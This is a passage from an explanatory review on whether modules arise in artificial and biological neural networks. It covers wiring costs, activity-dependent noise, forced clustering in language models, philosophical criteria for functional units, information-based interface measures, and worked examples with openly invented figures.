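A strong tendency for the two digits to be equal prevented specialisation. This agrees with Dorrell and colleagues in the extreme case, because most combinations never occur if the digits are always equal. The two studies may differ on weaker correlations, which, on Dorrell and colleagues' account, should have little effect on specialisation as long as every combination still occurs. But the energy argument does not directly apply to the 2021 networks, at least, because they used tanh, which allows negative activity.

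Specialisation also changed from moment to moment. It dropped as soon as well-connected groups began to communicate, and kept falling if the images were noisy. When only one digit was visible, both groups started to specialise in that digit. Someone who measured the same network at two times could reach opposite conclusions about whether it had separate parts.

### Wiring costs and changing goals

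Biologists had asked earlier why evolution would produce modules. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small logic circuits on a computer and regularly switched the goal. For one goal, the circuits had to compute whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". The circuits evolved separate parts for the two comparisons, so they could adapt to a new goal by changing only the part that combined the results. Circuits evolved with a fixed goal usually did not develop separate parts.

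Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) showed that networks can evolve to be more modular, even when their goal stays the same, if selection favours few connections as well as good performance. Their small networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial eye. In a network of 20 neurons, linking every pair takes 190 connections, while linking every pair within two groups of ten takes only 90. If each side of the eye needs only its own group, the other 100 connections don't improve performance, so selection favours networks without them.

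A penalty on connections doesn't favour modules in every task, since a network can also reduce its connections by becoming sparse throughout. The penalty may also not be enough on its own to produce modules. Béna and Goodman point out that in two studies that used such penalties, modules appeared only after the researchers added another technique.

One such method gives every neuron a position and penalises long connections. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes how researchers used a version of it called brain-inspired modular training on recurrent networks. Ordinary networks already had groups of neurons that were active together on related tasks, but the neurons in each group were scattered. The spatial constraints made the groups compact. As with the sheet-like models in the previous section, this compactness should not count as evidence that the functions had become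 more separate.

### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete argue in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) that artificial networks tend to mix their processing because modular solutions are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible solutions. To separate two groups of units completely, training must bring every weight between them to zero, while countless other settings of those weights may solve the task equally well.

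Their remedy imitates brain cells, whose firing is noisier when they are more active. In a Poisson process, a standard model of such firing, the variance of the noise equals the average activity. Suppose a neuron with an average activity of 4 sends its signal through a weight of 0.5. The weight passes on noise with a variance of 0.5² × 4 = 1. If the signal is useful to the receiving neuron, the connection may be worth keeping despite the noise. If not, the connection only makes the network less accurate, so training favours removing it. Ordinary weight decay penalises a weight according to its size, regardless of how active the sending neuron is.

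Qian and colleagues report that this kind of noise, combined with non-linear responses, leads networks to learn modular solutions to modular tasks. A penalty that multiplies weights by activations has the same effect without randomness. Standard penalties and linear networks do not reproduce everything the team observed.

However, the number of training examples required grows exponentially with the number of separate dimensions in the task. If two dimensions took 100 examples, four might take 10,000. The researchers also found that networks with modules built in from the start withstood noise better and generalised far beyond their training data. This shows that modules can be useful on modular tasks, even though training may seldom produce them.

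### Are forced modules functionally distinct?

A more direct way to obtain modules is to reward them during training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and calculated

C = sum of squared weights within clusters / sum of all squared weights.

The clusterability score C is 1 if no weights connect different clusters, and 1/k if the weights are spread evenly over k equal clusters. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two clusters the researchers found scored only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Other clusterability scores also show weak grouping in trained networks.

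They then trained networks to reduce errors and increase C at the same time. They usually used four clusters and made each one a block of consecutive neurons, since starting from a better division made no lasting difference. A small transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with all of its components fully divided.

The forced clusters did not divide the work more clearly than arbitrary ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks of neurons in an ordinary network also specialised in classes. Without this comparison, the researchers could easily have credited the specialisation to their training method.

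Their results for language models were no more encouraging. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions and found that, with or without forced clusters, hardly any specialisation in particular kinds of question emerged. The version with forced clusters also performed worse. In GPT-2, they switched off all but one of the four clusters in a layer. For 80 per cent of the test items, no single cluster was enough for a correct prediction. For the rest, usually only one or two clusters could individually produce one, whereas in the ordinary model three or four often could. The forced clusters were therefore less interchangeable, but the researchers did not identify a task specific to any of them.

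The method did change how the CIFAR-10 network worked. For each class, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that the class did not depend on, then compared the sizes of the remaining circuits. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those in the clustered network. The missing connections between clusters can't explain this difference, since they made up less than 0.4 per cent of the network. Forced clusters may thus help a researcher trace how a network recognises ships, even if none of the clusters is a ship module.

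There are two likely reasons why the clusters had no clear jobs. The score depends only on the weights, so it is the same however the network divides tasks among the clusters. The researchers also applied it to one matrix at a time, so information could still cross between clusters elsewhere in the network. Béna and Goodman's results suggest that even a small amount of this exchange is enough to mix the functions of two groups. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the clusters may instead specialise in something finer or coarser than the categories tested.

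Instead of relying on ordinary training to separate functions, a designer can decide in advance which part of a network learns from which data. Golechha and colleagues mention this method, called gradient routing. It can produce a part with a known function that someone can later remove, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training would have separated that function on its own.

### Which conditions hold for language models?

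Most of the evidence in this section comes from small networks with clearly defined variables. The table compares the conditions that favour separate parts with how large language models are usually trained.

| Condition | Ordinary language-model training |
|---|---|
| No negative activity | Holds in part at most, since common activation functions let some negative values through |
| Cost on activity | Usually absent |
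| Cost on weights | Common, in the form of weight decay |
| Variables that can be extreme in every combination | Unmeasured |
| Tasks that depend on context | Holds, since the right next word depends on the text before it |
| Low-dimensional input | Unmeasured, and doubtful because each token enters as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers |
| Separate inputs for separate functions | Absent, since all text enters the same way |
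| Few connections | Absent in dense models |
| Too few neurons for everything there is to learn | Plausible, but untested as a cause of modules |
| Long connections cost more | Absent |
| Goals that alternate | Absent, since the goal is always to predict the next token |
| Noise that grows with activity | Usually absent |

In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, only the penalty on activity determines whether neurons mix, and the result is the same for any value of λ. They name weight decay as the machine-learning counterpart of their penalty on weights, so weight decay alone does not satisfy the energy condition and gives no reason to expect pure neurons.

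Dropout comes closest to the noise that Qian and colleagues describe, because silencing a very active neuron disturbs the next layer more than silencing a quiet one. It also strengthened the grouping in some of the image networks discussed in earlier sections. But many recent language models train with little or no dropout.

If Johnston and Fusi's results carry over, a language model with high-dimensional inputs and many context-dependent tasks should keep functions in separate subspaces more often than in separate neurons. The grammar and meaning subspaces that Saha and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL fit this expectation, but they are weak evidence without ablations. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that neurons for particular languages arose because each language has its own tokens. If so, these neurons fit a different condition, which resembles the separable inputs in Béna and Goodman's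 experiments.

Of the conditions discussed here, only the reward for clusters has been tested directly in language models, and Golechha and colleagues applied it by fine-tuning models that had already finished their main training. By then, the arrangement of functions may have been hard to change. A better test would be to train several small language models from the beginning, identical except for one condition, such as a penalty on activity. If the condition creates modules, the damage to a given function should drop more abruptly in the models trained with it as ablations move away from that function's peak.

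## What would justify treating a region as one functional unit?

An abrupt drop in damage at a region's edge is one good reason to treat the region as a unit. Researchers also use other criteria, and a region can meet some but not others. The table lists six criteria, each with a result that would count against a region meeting it.

| Criterion | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Border: function changes faster at the edge than elsewhere | The difference across the edge shrinks to nothing as the researcher compares closer and closer neurons |
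| Coherence: the members behave alike or work together | Some members respond to different things, or have stronger ties to neurons outside the region |
| Selective causal role: one function depends on the region much more than others do | Damage to the region harms other functions just as much |
| Narrow interface: little information passes between the region and the rest | The rest of the network reacts to fine details of the region's activity |
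| Stability: the region reappears with other starting weights, thresholds, data and methods | The region moves, changes size or disappears |
| Prediction: treating the region as a group predicts the effects of new interventions | A model with continuous coordinates predicts them better |

### Rooms and cubicles

Coherence and a narrow interface both follow from near-decomposability. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) used this term for systems whose parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly, but not negligibly, between them.

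His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. For each degree of difference between two cubicles, heat flow changes the temperature of each by 1 degree per hour if they share a room and by 0.01 degrees per hour if they don't. The starting temperatures below are invented.

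| Time | Room A, cubicle 1 | Room A, cubicle 2 | Room B, cubicle 1 | Room B, cubicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0° | 20.0° | 18.0° | 8.0° |
| 2 hours | 24.6° | 24.5° | 13.5° | 13.4° |
| 3 days | 19.3° | 19.3° | 18.7° | 18.7° |

In the short run, each room reaches its own temperature almost independently of the other. In the long run, the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. If a region of a network had this property, a researcher studying the rest of the network could use a short summary of the region instead of tracking all its neurons.

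Near-decomposability is a matter of degree. With a rate of 0.01 between rooms, temperature differences within a room disappear about 50 times as fast as differences between rooms. With a rate of 0.5, they disappear only 1.5 times as fast, and no rate in between marks the point where the rooms stop being separate. Simon sets an upper limit, epsilon, on the strength of links between subsystems, and notes that fewer systems qualify when epsilon is smaller.

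He also describes an economy as nearly decomposable into industries, except that consumers have strong links to most of them. A network in which every task depends on the same few neurons would need a similar exception.

*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the further difficulty that causes can be non-linear. A weak link can then have a large effect, for instance by pushing a circuit's feedback from just below 100 per cent to just above it. A low total connection weight between two regions therefore does not show that they work independently. Simon's distinction between the short and the long run also has no direct counterpart in a network that passes each input through its layers only once.

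### Components of a mechanism

Ablation tests whether a region has a causal role, but it doesn't settle what evidence would show that the region is part of a mechanism. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, in which changing the part must change the activity of the whole, and changing the activity of the whole must change the part. If neither happens, the part is irrelevant. To test a supposed addition region, a researcher would ablate it to see whether addition suffers, and switch the network from grammar to addition to see whether the region's activity changes.

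The second experiment alone would count too many things as part of the mechanism. Blood flow in the brain rises when a person performs a mental task, but preventing the rise does not prevent the task, so Craver excludes blood flow from the mechanism. A neuron that reacts to sums without affecting the answer is a similar case.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the test is impossible as Craver stated it. He required ideal interventions, which change one thing and affect others only through it. But an activity consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change it without directly changing some of the parts. According to *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, interventions that change both do not establish which parts are components unless researchers add further restrictions. In a language model, for example,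 switching the task from grammar to addition changes the activity of many neurons, some of which may have nothing to do with adding.

*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that something must be wrong with this criticism, since scientists routinely manipulate wholes and parts. This is a fair defence of the experiments but a weaker one of the definition, because an experiment can be useful without being an ideal intervention.

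In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, avoided the problem by describing an activity through its input and output. Their example is a worm that moves backwards when someone taps its head. The tap is the input, the movement is the output, and the mechanism is whatever lies on the causal path between them. Four conditions together are enough to show that a part belongs to it:

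- When researchers give the input but block the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
- When they stimulate the part, the output occurs.
- When they give the input and the output follows, they also detect the part's activity.
- The activity they block or stimulate is of the same kind as the activity they detect, and in an overlapping range.

In a network, the last condition rules out evidence from activations far outside a neuron's normal range, such as those zero ablation can produce.

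A part can fail these conditions and still belong to the mechanism. People have two kidneys, and either one can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own. Removing one therefore has no effect on this function, even though both contribute to it. The same problem arises in a network when backup neurons can take over from the ones removed.

Baumgartner and Casini object that the revised test can't exclude anything, because failing it proves nothing. They add that it turns the relation between a whole and its parts into an ordinary causal relation, and *Rethinking interlevel experiments* reaches a similar conclusion. People who study networks can probably accept the second objection, because they want to know the causal path from input to output. The first is more serious, because drawing a border around a region requires saying which neurons lie outside it.

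A region that passes these tests is a component, but it may serve many functions. Neurons that every task needs would pass the tests for addition, grammar and any other function. To show that a region has a selective role, researchers have to repeat the experiments with other functions and compare the results.

### The language network as a natural kind

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) combine several of the criteria to argue, in *The language network as a natural kind*, that the human brain contains a real unit for language. They use "natural kind" to mean a meaningful grouping of brain areas, based on how the areas respond and how closely they work together. The network's areas are at the front and side of the brain, usually in the left half.

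Their evidence for coherence is that the areas' activity rises and falls together and that the areas respond similarly, even to particular sentences. An area can fail this test. The researchers first included an area in the angular gyrus, farther back in the brain, because it responded more to sentences than to lists of invented words. They later removed it because it had weaker ties to the other areas, responded strongly to meaningful material other than language, and was not sensitive to complex grammar. Removing it was reasonable, but removing areas that don't fit makes the remaining group look more coherent, so the final group's coherence needs checking on new data.

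The parts of a functional unit can also work together without responding similarly. The parts of a heart do different things and still make up one organ. Likewise, if one set of neurons adds digits and another carries, their responses may differ even though both belong to the same mechanism for addition.

As evidence of selectivity, Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else they compare, including music, arithmetic and faces. People with damage mainly in these areas lose language but can still reason, do mathematics and understand other people, which is separate evidence that the network plays a causal role in language. Judging the meaning of pictures also activates the network somewhat, but patients with severe language loss can still do it, so this activation does not show that the task depends on the network.

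The network also seems stable. In two people scanned twice, about two and five years apart, it stayed in nearly the same place. Its position varies from person to person, but researchers have found corresponding areas with both speech and writing, and in speakers of many languages. According to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified*, Cory Shain and Fedorenko could detect it from brain activity alone, even when people were resting or doing a puzzle.

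Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject the argument. They object that researchers define the network as whatever responds more to language than to scrambled language, then test the same regions for a preference for language. They also think averaging exaggerates selectivity. For example, if half of a region's voxels responded to music with an increase of 1 and half with a decrease of 1, the average would be zero and the region would seem unresponsive to music. Finally, they find it implausible that the network could still understand text if someone cut it out and kept it alive in a vat.

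The objection about circularity is only partly right. Fedorenko and colleagues use one part of the data to find the areas and another to measure their responses, and the definition doesn't guarantee a weak response to arithmetic or music. The task-free results don't depend on the definition either. Fedorenko (2025) replied to the objection about averaging that each region contains tens of voxels, not tens of thousands, and that even voxels tuned to meaning respond only to language. She agrees that many other parts of the brain respond to language too. The thought experiment with the vat requires the network to understand language without any help, but the natural-kind argument doesn't depend on that. The network can be a unit and still need other parts of the brain, just as a heart is a unit even though it can't keep anyone alive without lungs.

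Fedorenko and colleagues write that function may change gradually between neighbouring areas, with cells of mixed selectivity in between, but that this would not matter because the peaks would still differ. Their argument therefore does not depend on a border and is compatible with a continuum with peaks, although they call the network a natural kind.

They also warn against taking its name too literally. Following a story from one sentence to the next is part of using language, but other networks do this. A region can be a real unit even when no everyday word describes exactly what it does.

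### Stability in artificial networks

Stability is harder to test in artificial networks, because neuron 57 in one network need not do the same job as neuron 57 in another that started from different weights. Researchers have to match regions by what they do, for instance by how much ablating each region lowers performance on each of ten tasks.

Within a single network, researchers can compare the neurons directly. Suppose they use two datasets to identify arithmetic neurons in a layer of 1,000, and each yields a set of 200. By chance, the two sets would share about 40 neurons. If they share 150, the overlap is clearly not due to chance. But if the remaining 50 neurons in each set all lie along the region's edge, the region has a stable peak but an unstable border. A single overlap score doesn't show where the sets differ, so researchers should check that too.

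### How much information passes between two regions?

A narrow interface is difficult to measure from the weights, because a strong connection may carry a signal that never changes. Some researchers in AI alignment have therefore proposed measuring information instead. Mutual information is the number of bits that the state of one region, A, reveals about the state of another, B:

I(A; B) = sum over all pairs of states of p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

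where p(a, b) is the probability that A is in state a while B is in state b. It is zero if the regions are independent.

Mutual information between two regions does not show that one sends information to the other, because both may compute the same thing from the same input. Suppose a network receives a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely. In one version, regions A and B both receive the digit and separately compute whether it is odd or even. In another, only A receives the digit, and it sends the answer to B. The mutual information between A and B is 1 bit in both versions.

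Subtracting what the regions share through the input would leave nothing in either version, because the input fully determines the activity in the rest of an ordinary network. The proposed solution is to intervene by running the network on one digit but replacing A's activity with its activity on another digit, chosen at random. The researcher then measures how much information B's activity contains about the replacement.

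| Measure | A and B work separately | A sends the answer to B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mutual information once the input is known | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information after random replacement | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Only the last measure distinguishes the two versions. It also shows how narrow the interface is, because only 1 of the digit's 3.3 bits passes from A to B.

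A researcher could score a whole network by finding the division into two parts that exchange the least information, then dividing the average exchange across many random divisions by this minimum. If random divisions exchange 40 bits on average and the minimum is 5, the score is 8. The score needs a correction for size, since splitting off a single inactive neuron would bring the minimum down to zero. There are about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 neurons into two groups, so an algorithm can examine only a tiny fraction of them.

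Estimating the probabilities is even harder. If researchers sort each neuron's activation into ten levels, a region of six neurons has a million possible states, and a region of 50 has 10⁵⁰. No dataset could contain more than a tiny share of the larger region's states. Suppose two large regions, A and B, are independent, and neither repeats a state in a million samples. Each observed state of A then occurs with exactly one state of B, so A appears to predict B perfectly. Estimating mutual information directly from these counts gives log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, when the true value is zero.

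One way around this is to train a second network to predict B's activity from the replaced activity of A. But a poor predictor will miss some of the information and make the interface look narrower than it is. Another way is to force everything A sends through a few numbers and find how few are enough for the network to still perform the task. This measures what the task requires, which may be less than what the regions normally exchange.

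Even a small amount of information passed between regions can be important. If one bit determines whether B adds or multiplies, changing that bit would change everything B does. The language network exchanges information with many other systems when people talk, yet Fedorenko and colleagues still count it as separate. A narrow interface makes a region easier to study in isolation, but researchers don't have to require one for every kind of unit.

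### Predicting ablations that nobody has tried

As suggested in an earlier section, researchers can check whether a neuron's cluster predicts the damage from ablating it as well as its exact score does. For a fair comparison, the cluster model and the score model should have the same number of adjustable parameters, and researchers should test both on ablations they did not use for fitting.

Suppose a researcher orders eight blocks of neurons by how strongly they connect to the neurons that receive numbers. A clustering algorithm puts only blocks 1–4 in an "arithmetic group". The table gives invented figures for the arithmetic accuracy lost, in percentage points, when she ablates each block in two networks.

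| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 20 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Network 2 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

She fits both models to blocks 1, 3, 6 and 8 and holds out the others. The group model has two values, the average loss inside the group and the average loss outside it. For network 1, these are 17.5 and 3.5. The continuous model is a straight line, which also has two values. For network 1, the line that fits best is

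loss = 22.9 − 2.76 × block number.

For network 2, the group averages are 17 and 2, and the line is 21.4 − 2.66 × block number. The next table shows how far each prediction is from the true loss on the held-out blocks.

| Held-out block | Network 1, groups | Network 1, line | Network 2, groups | Network 2, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
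| 7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Average error | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The continuous model predicts clearly better in network 1, and the group model predicts clearly better in network 2. Nearly all the evidence comes from blocks 4 and 5, next to the supposed border, so the choice of held-out blocks matters a great deal. If the researcher had tested only blocks 2 and 7 in network 1, the average errors would have been 0.5 and 0.4, and she would have had no reason to prefer either model.

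In this comparison, the group model might fit better only because the continuous model uses a straight line. A smooth curve that drops steeply in the middle would also fit network 2. Such a curve has more adjustable values than a line, so the group model should get more too, perhaps through a third group. But with enough groups, it can approximate any continuum. The continuous model can also fit worse because the researcher chose the wrong coordinate. If the effects vary smoothly with some property she did not measure, the blocks may look like groups only because her coordinate misses most of the variation.

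The differences must also exceed the variation between repeated measurements. If both models predict equally well, the researcher can reasonably use the groups because they are simpler to describe, but she has no evidence that the network is divided.

### Do researchers find units or choose them?

On the realist view, a network or brain has certain units whether or not anyone has a use for them. Calling the language network a natural kind expresses this view. Shain takes a similar approach in Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain's Language Network*, where he describes trying to set aside preconceptions about language and start from brain activity. The best argument for realism is that different methods agree. If researchers merely imposed the language network on the data, we would not expect comparing responses to sentences and to invented words to pick out the same areas as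 analysing activity at rest. But a strong peak on a continuum would also produce this agreement, so the agreement is better evidence for where the unit is than for where its edges are.

On the pragmatic view, treating a region as one unit is justified if doing so serves a purpose. Simon notes that astronomers treat whole stars or galaxies as elementary for some purposes, and that biologists may start from cells, proteins or amino acids. He calls where they stop dividing a system "somewhat arbitrary". Craver and colleagues define a mechanism by what it does. On their account, a worm has mechanisms for the things it does, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole, and a mechanism's boundaries often don't match those of a cell or an organ. In a neural network, the same neuron could belong to one mechanism for addition and another for computer code.

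Simon also suggests that complex systems without nearly separate parts may largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, science's long record of finding units is a biased sample, which is a reason to be careful with the realist argument.

On the pragmatic view, the purpose determines which criteria matter, but whether a region meets them depends on the network. Someone who wants to remove arithmetic from a network can't do it by declaring 200 random neurons to be the arithmetic unit. The pragmatic and realist views lead to different expectations about borders. If a region is a unit in the realist's sense, people with different purposes should draw its border in roughly the same place, whereas on a continuum the best border should move when the purpose changes.

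### What editing, monitoring and explanation require

Two hypothetical layers of 1,000 neurons, neither with a border, show how much the purpose matters. The first has the linear gradient from arithmetic to grammar described earlier. In the second, contributions to arithmetic peak steeply at one end, halving every 100 neurons, and contributions to grammar follow the same pattern from the other end.

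The table also includes a monitor that adds up evidence from many neurons to detect whether the network is doing arithmetic. Its entry assumes that each neuron's signal is proportional to its contribution, that noise is independent across neurons, and that a monitor reading all the neurons would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Straight-line gradient | Steep peak |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arithmetic from the first 200 neurons | 36% | 75% |
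| Neurons to remove to eliminate 90% of arithmetic | 684 | 331 |
| Share of grammar lost by removing them | 47% | 1% |
| Accuracy of a monitor reading only the first 200 neurons | 98.2% | 99.8% |

An editor who wants to remove a function needs a region that has a selective causal role and contains most of the function. On the straight-line gradient, removing most of the function would ruin grammar. On the steep peak, the editor can remove 90 per cent of arithmetic with almost no damage to grammar, even though neuron 332 contributes only 0.7 per cent less than neuron 331. The slope is so steep that the exact cutoff hardly matters.

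Monitoring requires less, since the first 200 neurons are enough for a fairly accurate monitor on either layer, even where they supply only 36 per cent of arithmetic. These neurons do not need a causal role, as long as they reliably react when the network does arithmetic. A monitor also needs stability, because it fails if the activity moves to other neurons on new kinds of text or after further training. If neurons share noise, reading more of them helps less than the table suggests.

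Explanation is the most demanding purpose. To explain how the network adds, a researcher needs neurons that work together, a narrow interface so that she can summarise the rest of the network, and a description that predicts the effects of new interventions. On the straight-line gradient, an account of the first 200 neurons would leave out 64 per cent of the contribution to arithmetic. Even on the steep peak it would leave out a quarter, and a model that treated all 200 as equivalent would be wrong about most of them, since the first contributes four times as much as the last. She can still study the peak to find out what its neurons calculate, but to explain how much each neuron matters, she needs its position on the slope.
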